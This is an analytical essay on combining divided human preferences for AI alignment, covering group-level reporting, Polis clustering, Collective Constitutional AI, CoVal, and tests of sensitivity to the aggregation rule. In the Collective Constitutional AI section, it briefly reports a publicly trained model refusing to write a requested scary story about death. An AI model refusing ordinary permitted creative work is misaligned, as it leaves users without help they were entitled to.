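Sometimes the average is an option people can live with. If members of a club want to spend between £400 and £600 on a party, £500 is a sensible budget. It is less sensible if half want a £1,000 dinner and the other half think the club shouldn't spend anything, because £500 might buy a bad dinner and still offend the people who objected to the expense. Many moral disputes are like the second case, and finding out whether people would accept the midpoint requires asking them about it directly.

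## What should a report broken down by group show?

Suppose again that half of the panel of 100 live in cities and half in the country. A company that published only the averages would announce that refusal had won, with 5.12 against 4.82 for permission with limits. A *disaggregated report* shows the distribution of answers, overall and by group, beside that combined result:

| | Everyone (100) | City (50) | Country (50) |
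|---|---|---|---|
| Full permission, average | 3.26 | 4.90 | 1.62 |
| Permission with limits, average | 4.82 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Refusal, average | 5.12 | 3.20 | 7.04 |
| Refusal's lead over limits | 0.30 ± 0.85 | −1.80 ± 0.83 | 2.40 ± 1.24 |
| People rating refusal 2 / 6 / 10 | 51 / 20 / 29 | 40 / 5 / 5 | 11 / 15 / 24 |

The ± figures are 95% margins of error, calculated as if the panel were a random sample of a larger population. City dwellers clearly prefer limits to refusal, and country dwellers clearly prefer the reverse. The company would have announced refusal's overall lead, but that is the only one of the three leads that could easily be due to chance.

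A full report would contain:

1. the whole distribution of answers, including people who skipped the question or were undecided;
2. each group's result, with the number of people and the margin of error;
3. any group whose own result differs from the overall one;
4. the reasons people gave, counted by group;
5. who was missing, whether the survey never reached them, screened them out or dropped them later.

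Which groups reverse the result depends on the aggregation rule. When the rule is averaging, city dwellers reverse it. In a head-to-head vote, country dwellers do, preferring limits to full permission by 39 to 11 while the whole panel prefers full permission by 51 to 49. The check for reversals should therefore use the same rule as the published result. A reversal doesn't prove the result wrong, because when groups are divided, any decision disappoints one of them.

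A report should include people's reasons because the same rating can call for different responses. If the 15 country dwellers who rated refusal 6 doubt that the assistant can apply limits reliably, better limits might win them over. But better limits won't help if they think the requests are wrong in themselves.

What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Truthfulness was the most popular request in the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. They also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those contained an error, and in two cases the participant picked the response with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to print what people said they wanted beside what they chose.

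The last item on the list is easy to neglect, because a margin of error doesn't account for people who had no chance to answer. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this screen drew nonsense answers. By the figures they cite, 42% of Americans hadn't heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. Their participants are therefore better described as Americans who follow AI than as Americans in general, though the researchers assumed that the screen wouldn't bias the sample much.

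### How much a small group's result is worth

If a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ people supports a policy, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 60% of respondents support a policy, the margin of error is 3 points with 1,000 people, 7 points with 200 and 14 points with 50. Someone who surveys 1,000 people can be fairly confident that a majority supports the policy. In a group of 50, actual support could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so we can't tell whether most of the group supports it. The gap between two groups of 50 has to be about 19 points to exceed its own margin of error.

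Groups shrink quickly when an analyst combines characteristics. Splitting 1,000 people by two genders, four age bands and five regions leaves 40 groups with an average of 25 people each. Recruiting extra people from small groups helps. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of its members. A surveyor can recruit 200 instead and give each a quarter of the usual weight in the overall total.

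*Partial pooling* is a compromise between trusting each group's raw figure and giving every group the overall one. It moves each raw figure $\bar y_g$ towards the overall figure $\bar y$:

$$\hat\theta_g = w_g\,\bar y_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar y, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_g^2}.$$

Here $s_g$ is the standard error of the group's figure, which is larger for small groups, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true figures. Suppose overall support is 60% and $\tau$ is 5 points. If 40% of a group of 50 support the policy, the raw figure gets a weight of about a third and the estimate is 53%. If the group has 500 people instead, the estimate is 43%.

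Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across groups. However, it changes the figure most for a small group that really does disagree with everyone else, which is awkward in a report meant to reveal minority views. The pooled estimate also depends heavily on $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 15 points, the estimate for the group of 50 is 44% instead of 53%, and a survey with only a few groups gives little evidence about which value of $\tau$ is right. It seems safest to print the raw figure, the pooled figure and the group's size together.

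Checking many groups produces false discoveries. If 20 groups all share the overall view and an analyst tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for links between ten kinds of personal characteristic and 13 values, which makes at least 130 comparisons. At the 5% level, about six or seven of 130 would look significant by chance alone.

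A strict remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. By that standard, we could keep their finding that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for a helpful, friendly assistant, but we would discard the finding that Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers present all these results as hypotheses for later work. This is right even for the stronger results, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which categories to merge and then to test those that remained.

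### Groups fixed in advance

An analyst can only report by group if the dataset records who gave each answer. Developers often want one clean label per example, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and lose the raters' identities in producing it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo et al., 2023) describes a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations that records raters' gender, age and racial or ethnic group. It includes many ratings of each item and stores the votes as distributions across these groups, so other researchers can apply different aggregation rules to the same ratings.

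*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) later used DICES to demonstrate a standard way of describing datasets, with a field for raters' demographics. This makes it easier to find out who the raters were. But repeating an analysis by group requires a link between each rating and its rater, not just a description of the pool.

PRISM, the source of the 1,500 descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied, pairs a survey with participants' conversations with AI models. It includes samples that match the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that PRISM covers only one African country and two South American ones. It is worth keeping people's words as well as their identities, because the words allowed Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale to sort the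 answers into values that the original survey had never listed.

The main advantage of demographic groups is that the analyst can choose them before seeing any answers, so nobody can draw the boundaries to fit a conclusion. They also allow comparisons between surveys, and they matter in their own right when a policy might burden one sex or ethnic group more than another.

People's views may not divide along demographic lines. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) analyses residents' feedback on the city budget in Austin, Texas, where views on the police shifted after an outside shock in 2020. Demographics didn't explain the shift satisfactorily, so the study grouped residents by their answers instead. One of the three clusters dominated among early participants, and another didn't appear until just before the shock. The clusters gave a clearer picture of the change, but they can't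 show on their own whether residents changed their minds or different residents started to take part.

### Groups found from the answers

Polis, an open-source website for public consultation, is the best-known tool that finds groups in this way. Participants vote on short statements and can add their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it forms *opinion groups*:

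1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. Most people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
3. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which the votes vary most. People who vote alike end up close together.
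4. Finally, it divides the map into groups by *k-means*, a method that chooses group centres to make the total squared distance from people to their group's centre as small as possible. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that gives the most compact and distinct ones.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling the gaps in the table of votes attributes views to people who never expressed them. In Huang and colleagues' Polis study, for example, participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements survived moderation. Even if every vote had been on one of those statements, 86% of the table would have been empty. Grossi adds that k-means can assign someone to a group whose centre is far from their own position.

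Another problem is that Polis always divides people into at least two groups, however united they are. If people's ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, dividing them in the middle produces groups with averages of 2.5 and 7.5, although there is no gap between the groups. Disagreement between two clusters is therefore weak evidence of a divided public, because the method forms clusters by separating people who disagree. A fairer test would form the clusters from half of the statements and compare them on the other half.

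The number of groups is also unstable. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. Polis had reported two groups in most of them. It updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where this was possible, usually upwards. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are better, and couldn't reproduce the original groups from the published data. Anyone who reports clusters should therefore publish the settings and show how the results change with one more or one fewer group.

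### How Collective Constitutional AI handled division

Huang and colleagues' project was a partnership between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It aimed to replace the company's written list of principles for a chatbot with one from the public. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees:

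$$C(s) = \prod_g \hat p_g(s), \qquad \hat p_g(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number in } g \text{ who agreed}}{2 + \text{number in } g \text{ who voted}}.$$

The 1 and the 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. The score is a Nash product with groups in place of people, so a large group can't make up for a small group's opposition. Suppose that group A contains 90% of participants and group B 10%:

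| A agrees | B agrees | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 0.57 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 74% | 99% | 76.5% | 0.73 |

The most popular statement scores lowest. The study's cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, and no statement could pass with less than 72.3% in either group. This cut-off has no democratic basis, because the researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list, to make the two lists comparable for training.

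The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 86% support in every group scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.47 with five. Gelauff's recalculations often changed the number of groups, which matters for anyone who sets a fixed cut-off.

Statements that divided the groups didn't reach the final list. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two examples: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. Leaving both out avoids imposing one group's view on the other through a written principle, but the chatbot will still face questions where the two ideals conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Readers can find the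 dispute in the published votes but not in the 75 final principles.

Agreement on the surviving principles may also be shallower than it looks. One of them favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's principles for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's own list wrote one. Some people who voted for the principle probably did not want that refusal. On standard tests, the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories.

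Widely shared views exist, and Polis is better at finding them than at measuring how common they are. Huang and colleagues conclude that public input could "transcend partisan divides", because most statements had broad support, but Gelauff's findings are a reason for some caution. About 82% of statements across the 119 conversations attracted more agreement than disagreement, so mostly favourable votes are normal for Polis. Under its usual formula, Polis also shows popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone liked had 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone disliked.

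### What CoVal keeps and drops

CoVal, the OpenAI dataset that includes the manager's request about hiring, records what people want from an answer to a particular question, which a vote on a general principle doesn't show. Each of its roughly 1,000 participants saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria and could then add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, which Hitzig and colleagues released in two versions.

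The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 for each prompt, along with its ratings, even when criteria contradict each other. To make the core version, a language model with human reviewers reworded all the criteria as positive instructions and merged those that repeated the same idea. They then aimed to choose up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

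One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another for including the Islamic context that explains the practice. Both had positive average ratings. The core version drops the criterion on Islamic context but keeps the one on simple analogies. It also includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts and a mention of gender equality.

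The core leaves out careless and unpopular suggestions, but it can also leave out a widely supported criterion that conflicts with a higher-scoring one. It also omits the ratings, since each remaining criterion counts equally towards an answer's score. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

Deciding which criteria are compatible also takes judgement. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about their family's beliefs on being gay, the core tells the assistant to avoid personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would welcome both instructions, but a parent with traditional beliefs is unlikely to see the second as neutral.

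To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three answers: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. The researchers averaged the rankings into one crowd ordering. The full version's scores ordered a pair of answers as the crowd did 75% of the time, and the core's scores did so 76% of the time. But both matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

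These figures are compatible because a combined ordering doesn't show how many people disagree with it. Suppose every comparison split the participants 70 to 30. A score that sided with the majority on 75% of comparisons would match 60% of individuals' choices (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). Even a score that always sided with the majority would match only 70% of them. A company that reported only the match with the majority would leave out every participant in the minority.

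The two versions ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence that dropping the conflicts does little harm. All three answers started from the one the crowd had liked best, so they probably differed less in moral stance than the original four, which a language model had generated to reflect different viewpoints.

CoVal's great strength is that readers can see why one answer beat another and can disagree. On the parent's question, one OpenAI model met all four core criteria and another met two. One of the criteria the second model missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. If a reader thinks an assistant shouldn't do this and deletes the criterion, the first model still wins, three to two.

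Hitzig and colleagues recommend showing results by subgroup when people are split, but this is harder for CoVal because an average of only 16.7 participants judged each prompt. About a third of participants were in the United States, so the other 18 countries had roughly 11 people per prompt between them. An analyst could combine prompts, for example to test whether people in one country consistently want more neutrality, but would first have to sort thousands of criteria into themes.

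A design with fewer prompts and more judgements on each would have made group results possible, but with less variety. For example, 20,000 judgements could be split as 200 on each of 100 prompts instead of 20 on each of 1,000. With four equal groups, each prompt would then have 50 people per group, giving a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. DICES, which has many ratings per item, is closer to this design. Having many prompts is probably better for finding unexpected values, but a developer who already suspects a particular division needs more people on each prompt.

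### Objections to reporting by group

Huang and colleagues chose not to break their results down by demographic group because they worried about privacy, about seeming to speak for particular groups, and about drawing attention to differences between groups. But they acknowledged that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalised people have a voice.

The worry about stereotypes is fair. For example, men were less likely to ask for a friendly, helpful assistant. Since 23% of all participants asked for one, the gap of 12.5 points means very roughly 17% of men and 29% of women did. A headline that women want friendly AI and men don't would misdescribe most of both groups. Explanations added afterwards can make the stereotyping worse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that German scepticism about machines might explain why people from Germanic Europe more often asked for prudence, but they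 didn't test this. A careful report would give the percentages in each group and leave out untested causes.

Group averages can also hide disagreement within a group. Country dwellers on the panel rate refusal 7.04 on average, but 11 of the 50 rate it 2, as most city dwellers do. This is a reason to print each group's full distribution, as in the bottom row of the opening table. Replacing demographic groups with clusters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some people are far from their cluster's centre.

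Results for small groups can reveal a person's answer even when a report contains no names. Suppose a firm reports that 12 of its 20 employees support a policy, and elsewhere that 12 of the 19 employees under 60 support it. Anyone who knows who the one older employee is can work out that this person doesn't. The usual protections are to set a minimum group size, merge small categories and avoid publishing tables that readers can subtract from one another. These protections hide the smallest minorities, whose views may be the most important to report. If the budget allows, recruiting more people from these groups is better than suppressing their results.

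Publishing individual answers increases the risk to participants. Gelauff could collect voting records from 271 conversations because Polis lets organisers publish them in anonymous form. Three possible votes on each of ten statements allow 59,049 combinations, so someone who knows a participant's opinions well might recognise their record. On a moral or political question, this could seriously harm the participant.

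There is less evidence on whether group reports harden divisions. People who learn that they belong to "Group A" could plausibly start to see Group B as opponents, and a tool that always finds at least two groups would make this more likely. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice method than by one from Polis. That is a reason to try other kinds of summary, although people can feel badly represented without becoming more hostile.

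Grossi discusses an alternative that represents minorities without putting anybody in a group. The organiser chooses the short list of statements with the highest score. Each person adds 1 to a list's score for the first statement on it that they support, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Suppose that 70 people support statements A, B and C, 30 support only D, and the list has three places. The list A, B, C scores 70 × (1 + ½ + ⅓), or about 128. The list A, B, D scores 70 × 1½ + 30, or 135, so the minority gets one of the places. But the list alone doesn't show how many people support each statement, or that those who support D reject the others, so it works better as an addition to a table of results than as a replacement for it.

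## How can one test whether a result depends on the rule?

On the panel of 100, three of the seven rules choose full permission (P), three choose permission with limits (L) and one chooses refusal (R). A company that ran only one rule would have no warning of this. *Rule sensitivity* is the extent to which the collective result changes when someone applies another defensible rule to the same profile. Testing for it is cheap, because the company already has the answers. A thorough test has six steps:

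1. Before seeing any answers, write down which rules are acceptable, why, and what will happen if they disagree.
2. Compute the winner under every rule on the list.
3. Compare the full rankings, not just the winners.
4. Repeat the calculation with other rating scales, group weights, sets of options and samples of people.
5. Find the smallest number of changed answers that would change each winner.
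6. Report the result as stable, rule-dependent or sample-dependent.

### Why the list of rules comes first

Suppose the company's managers look at the results before choosing their rules. They could cite plurality, head-to-head voting and the median to support permitting the requests, or Borda, maximin and the Nash product to support limits. Either way, they could truthfully say that three well-known rules support their policy. Readers couldn't tell from the managers' reasons that the rules had been chosen to fit the result, because each rule has a respectable defence.

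In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which voters favoured whichever voting rule helped their own candidate. They also worry about incumbents who change the rules before running for re-election.

The reasons for accepting a rule should come from the survey's purpose. This company might accept head-to-head voting because it gives everyone an equal say on each pair of policies, Borda because the company wants a policy that few people rank last, and the average because it collected ratings to learn how strongly people feel. It might exclude plurality, which ignores most of each ranking, and maximin, which lets one person's rating decide. The three rules on this sensible list choose three different policies.

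The plan therefore has to say what the company will do if different rules give different results. The company could treat one rule as decisive, keep the current policy or do more work on the question. Sometimes the data will reveal a problem that nobody foresaw, such as raters who read the scale backwards, and the company should then revise the analysis. It can publish the planned analysis next to the revised one and explain the change.

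### Comparing winners and rankings

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. Three policies make three pairs, so the distance here runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 3, for exact opposites.

| Rule | Ranking | Distance from plurality | From Copeland | From Borda | From maximin | From the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
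| Plurality | P, R, L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Copeland, median | P, L, R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Borda | L, P, R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximin, Nash product | L, R, P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utilitarian sum | R, L, P | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The seven rules produce five of the six possible rankings, and the sum's ranking is the reverse of Copeland's. The distance counts a swap at the bottom of a ranking as heavily as one at the top. Plurality and Borda are both one swap away from Copeland, but of the two only plurality picks the same winner. Comparing winners is more useful for choosing a single policy, while the distances matter more for drawing up a list of priorities.

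Rules usually agree more than this in real elections. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compared pairs of rules and found that they chose the same winner between 74% of the time (Borda and plurality) and 96% of the time (two rules that eliminate candidates in rounds). They agreed this often mainly because most of the elections had a Condorcet winner, which common rules tend to pick. The rules' full rankings agreed much less often. The panel of 100 also has a Condorcet winner, but it wins so narrowly that rules which use more than head-to-head majorities choose another option.

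How much the rule matters also depends on the topic. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared several rules on six political topics, scoring each rule's winners by how far they fell short of a standard of common ground. On abortion, 88% of Borda's winners came within 0.01 of the standard, compared with 45% of plurality's. On trust in institutions, the gap was smaller, at 83% to 58%. Choosing at random did better than plurality on both topics. If a company's rules agree on an easy question, they may still disagree on a divisive one.

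### Changing the scale, the weights and the options

The average chooses refusal only if a point means the same thing to everyone. One way to test how much this matters is to stretch each person's ratings so that their least favourite policy gets 0 and their favourite gets 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

| People | P | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 29 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
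| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Total | 51 | 66.95 | 45.67 |

L now has the highest average, and R drops from first to last. Stretching treats the 51's four-point range as equal to the 29's ten-point range, which removes much of the information about strength that the average was supposed to use. The new ranking shows that refusal can't win without that information, but it doesn't prove that the original average was wrong.

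A finer test is to work out how much people's scales would have to differ to change the result. Suppose that one point from a member of the 51 is worth $k$ points from anyone else. Refusal's lead over limits is then $183 - 153k$ points, so refusal wins only while $k$ is below about 1.2. Limits win between 1.2 and 4.1, and full permission wins above 4.1. If the 51 are just a fifth more reserved than the others in their scoring, the company would be refusing requests because of a difference in scoring style.

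Group weights matter nearly as much. Half of the panel lives in cities. If city dwellers made up more than 57% of the population the panel is meant to represent, averaging would select limits instead of refusal. If they made up less than 48%, limits would win head-to-head instead of full permission. An analyst therefore needs to know the population's make-up to within a few points to be sure of either result.

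An analyst can test the option set by dropping each losing option in turn, which would show that Borda's result depends on including refusal as an option. Near-duplicate options, which can also distort reward models, need a separate check. If the company had offered two almost identical versions of full permission, the 51 supporters might have split 26 to 25 between them, and plurality would have chosen refusal with 29 votes.

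### How many answers would have to change?

Suppose that one of the 51 adopts the view of the 20. Full permission (P) then ties with both of its rivals. If a second person does the same, L beats P by 51 to 49 and becomes the head-to-head winner, while P still wins under plurality with 49 first places. Under the median rule, the first switch changes the winner from P to L, and the second changes it to R. R's median rating rises from 2 to 6 at the second switch because the people who rated it 2 are no longer a majority.

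The table below gives the smallest number of people who could change each rule's winner by changing their answers in any way. The last column gives the approximate share of *bootstrap* draws in which the winner stays the same. The bootstrap repeatedly draws 100 people at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and recalculates the winner from their answers.

| Rule | Winner | Fewest people who could change it | New winner | Same winner when redrawn |
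|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | 12 | R | 99% |
| Copeland | P | 1 | L | 54% |
| Median | P | 1 | L | 54% |
| Borda | L | 5 | P | 92% |
| Utilitarian sum | R | 2 | L | 75% |
| Maximin | L | 1 | R | 100% |
| Nash product | L | 1 | R | 95% |

Maximin's row shows why both tests are useful. One person who rates L at 0 can overturn its choice, but nobody on the panel gave that rating, so resampling the panel never produces it. The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which people happened to be sampled, and the count of changed answers measures how vulnerable it is to a single eccentric or dishonest respondent.

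A large sample doesn't remove the second danger. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, has ranked the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two comparisons, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both comparisons the new leader had lost to a much smaller model, and the formula penalises surprising defeats heavily, so it is sensible to treat the two versions as tied.

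The company can use these results to classify its finding. A result is *stable* if every rule on the list picks the same option and that option passes the other tests. It is *rule-dependent* if the rules disagree, and *sample-dependent* if a rule's winner could easily change with a different group of respondents. The plan should also define "easily". If it requires a rule's winner to stay the same in at least 95% of redraws, all three of the company's rules fail, so its result is sample-dependent as well as rule-dependent. A survey of 10,000 people with the same mix of views would remove most of the doubt about sampling, but the three rules would still choose three different policies.

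### Aggregation by Consistency

Berker and colleagues propose a way to let the data choose among acceptable rules. Their method, *Aggregation by Consistency*, works as follows:

1. Split the voters into two groups at random.
2. Run each candidate rule on both groups separately.
3. Measure the Kendall tau distance between the rule's two rankings, counting half a point for any pair that is tied in either ranking.
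4. Repeat with many random splits, and keep the rule with the smallest average distance.

Each half is meant to stand in for a repeat of the whole survey. The penalty for ties stops a rule from scoring perfectly by ranking everything equal. Berker and colleagues also consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, because otherwise the most consistent rule would be one that always picks "refuse", however people vote.

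On the panel of 100, the average distances (out of 3) come out roughly like this:

| Rule | Average distance between halves |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.0 |
| Nash product | 0.1 |
| Plurality | 0.2 |
| Borda | 0.3 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.5 |
| Copeland | 1.8 |
| Median | 2.6 |

The method would keep maximin and so choose permission with limits. Almost every random half contains members of all three blocs, so the lowest rating of each policy almost never changes. The median does worst because the 51 usually have a majority in only one half, and its ranking then reverses completely between the halves.

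The same kind of rule can do badly on other data. Berker and colleagues tested ways of combining scores for 119 proposals to use an observatory's telescopes, each with six to eight reviews. They split the reviews in two and measured the distance between the resulting rankings as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so two unrelated rankings would be about 0.5 apart. Over 1,000 splits, the distance was 0.364 when proposals were ranked by their average score, 0.371 by their median, 0.409 by their highest score and 0.444 by their lowest. Ranking by the lowest score, the counterpart of maximin, was the least consistent method. Even the average wasn't very consistent, which suggests that more reviews per proposal would help more than a better formula.

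They found other practical uses for the test:

- **Radio telescope proposals.** In two rounds with more than 1,600 proposals each, Borda was about as consistent as any rule. Dropping each proposal's best and worst ranks before applying Borda, a reform that others had suggested, made the results less consistent.
- **City elections.** In 21 of 25 American elections between 2008 and 2012, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves, but it wasn't always the same rule. The cities used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and in some elections it was the least consistent rule tested. The 25 exclude ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent, so the full picture is kinder to the cities.
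- **Formula One.** Treating each race as a voter that ranks the drivers, the sport's changes to its points system in 2003 and 2010 both made season rankings more consistent.

### Is a consistent rule a fair one?

A rule that gives consistent results is arguably fairer than one that does not. If a policy wins only because the company happened to recruit one half of a pool of volunteers rather than the other, the losers can fairly complain that they lost by luck. Scientists take this complaint seriously in peer review. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separate panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of those accepted, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

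When voters are estimating something that has a correct answer, a rule's consistency can also be a sign of its accuracy. Berker and colleagues generated rankings from statistical models with a known correct order, and the rules that gave consistent results across splits also tended to come closest to that order. They compare their method to the standard statistical approach of choosing the estimator with the least random variation among those that are *unbiased*, meaning right on average.

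The comparison also shows a weakness, because low variation is useful in an estimator only once bias has been ruled out separately. Berker and colleagues instead require aggregation rules to treat voters and options equally. This requirement is much weaker, since all seven rules on the panel meet it and they still choose three different policies. There is also no agreed truth about how to weigh the 51's mild preference against the 29's strong one, so nobody can check which rule is right on average.

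A rule can become more consistent by ignoring some of people's preferences. Plurality scores better than Borda on the panel partly because it doesn't use second choices, where some of the variation is. In the two-group model of driverless cars, a rule that gave the majority every disputed case would be extremely consistent as long as each half contained the same majority. That consistency would not help the minority, which would lose every disputed case.

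When votes choose the rule, moving an option up some voters' rankings can also make the method switch to a rule that puts the option lower. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method that treats voters equally and handles reversed rankings symmetrically. It was usually rare in their simulations and in real data, but they assume that people don't adjust their votes to influence which rule the method picks.

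So consistency seems a reasonable way to choose between rules already shortlisted for moral reasons, and a very good way to find out whether a survey is too small. But it can't replace the moral reasons. On this panel it would select maximin, which the company excluded because one person's rating can decide the result.

### Does the rule change a trained model?

The tests described so far compare results on paper, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether different ways of handling disagreement produce different AI models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed on about 85% of them.

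The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small models. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity | Toxicity labels available |
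|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Took one rater's answer | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Kept only responses with full agreement | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. That conclusion calls for caution because the datasets differed in size. The last column, whose figures follow from the study's design and the rate of disagreement, shows that keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting and some twenty times as many as full agreement. More data usually helps, so the poor result for full agreement may be weak evidence about the effect of requiring consensus.

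Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one label per response. Averaging still did clearly better, which suggests that majority voting discards useful information. But majority voting was unusually weak here. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting barely beat a single rater's answer. Keeping every rating did slightly better than averaging, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A follow-up should give every method the same number of training examples, to isolate the effect of disagreement.

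The study also varied the rating scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers. The two-point version also dropped the neutral answers, so dataset size may again have affected the result.

Lower toxicity also does not show that a rule treated the raters fairly. The men in the study tended to find the same responses less toxic than the women did, so people disagreed about the quality that GPT-4o-mini was scoring. The experiment shows that the aggregation step can noticeably change a model's behaviour, at least for small models and prompts about gender, but whether a change is an improvement depends partly on whose idea of toxicity one uses.

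### Which compromise do people prefer?

Public opinion about the rules could be a reason to put a particular rule on the list. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to choose the best compromise between three proposals by a health department. In one case, two of the proposals were serious contenders. The first would cut the cost of a medical visit by \$1 for one group and \$101 for each of two others, and the second would cut it by \$51 for each of the three groups. Adding the savings favours the first, by 203 to 153, while multiplying them, which gives the Nash product, favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

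How often the two rules gave different results depended heavily on how the researchers generated the cases. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the results differed in 162 of 19,657 cases, or 0.8%. When benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, they differed in 17% of cases. The rates were low in three existing datasets, including 0.7% for cases from the Moral Machine and 1.5% for a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas. These figures are a poor guide to any particular survey, but a company can run both rules on its own data.

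Where the rules disagreed, people clearly preferred the Nash product. Participants who saw charts of the proposals chose the Nash product's option 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the chart, and the sum's option 11% to 18% of the time. The preference held even when the chart showed the sum as an area, which might have been expected to favour the sum. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%, but those participants may not have followed the task very well. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they picked it only 42% of the time, and guessing would have produced 33%.

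The result counts against treating the sum as the obvious default, but it doesn't show that people want the Nash product for moral disputes. Participants were dividing money, time and years of life between groups, and those are interests rather than judgements about what is right. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have nudged them towards proposals that give everyone something. Many could have chosen the equal split without doing anything like multiplication, although Moore and colleagues report that the Nash product also matched people's choices better than maximin or a sum with a penalty for inequality.

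### When an AI assistant picks the rule

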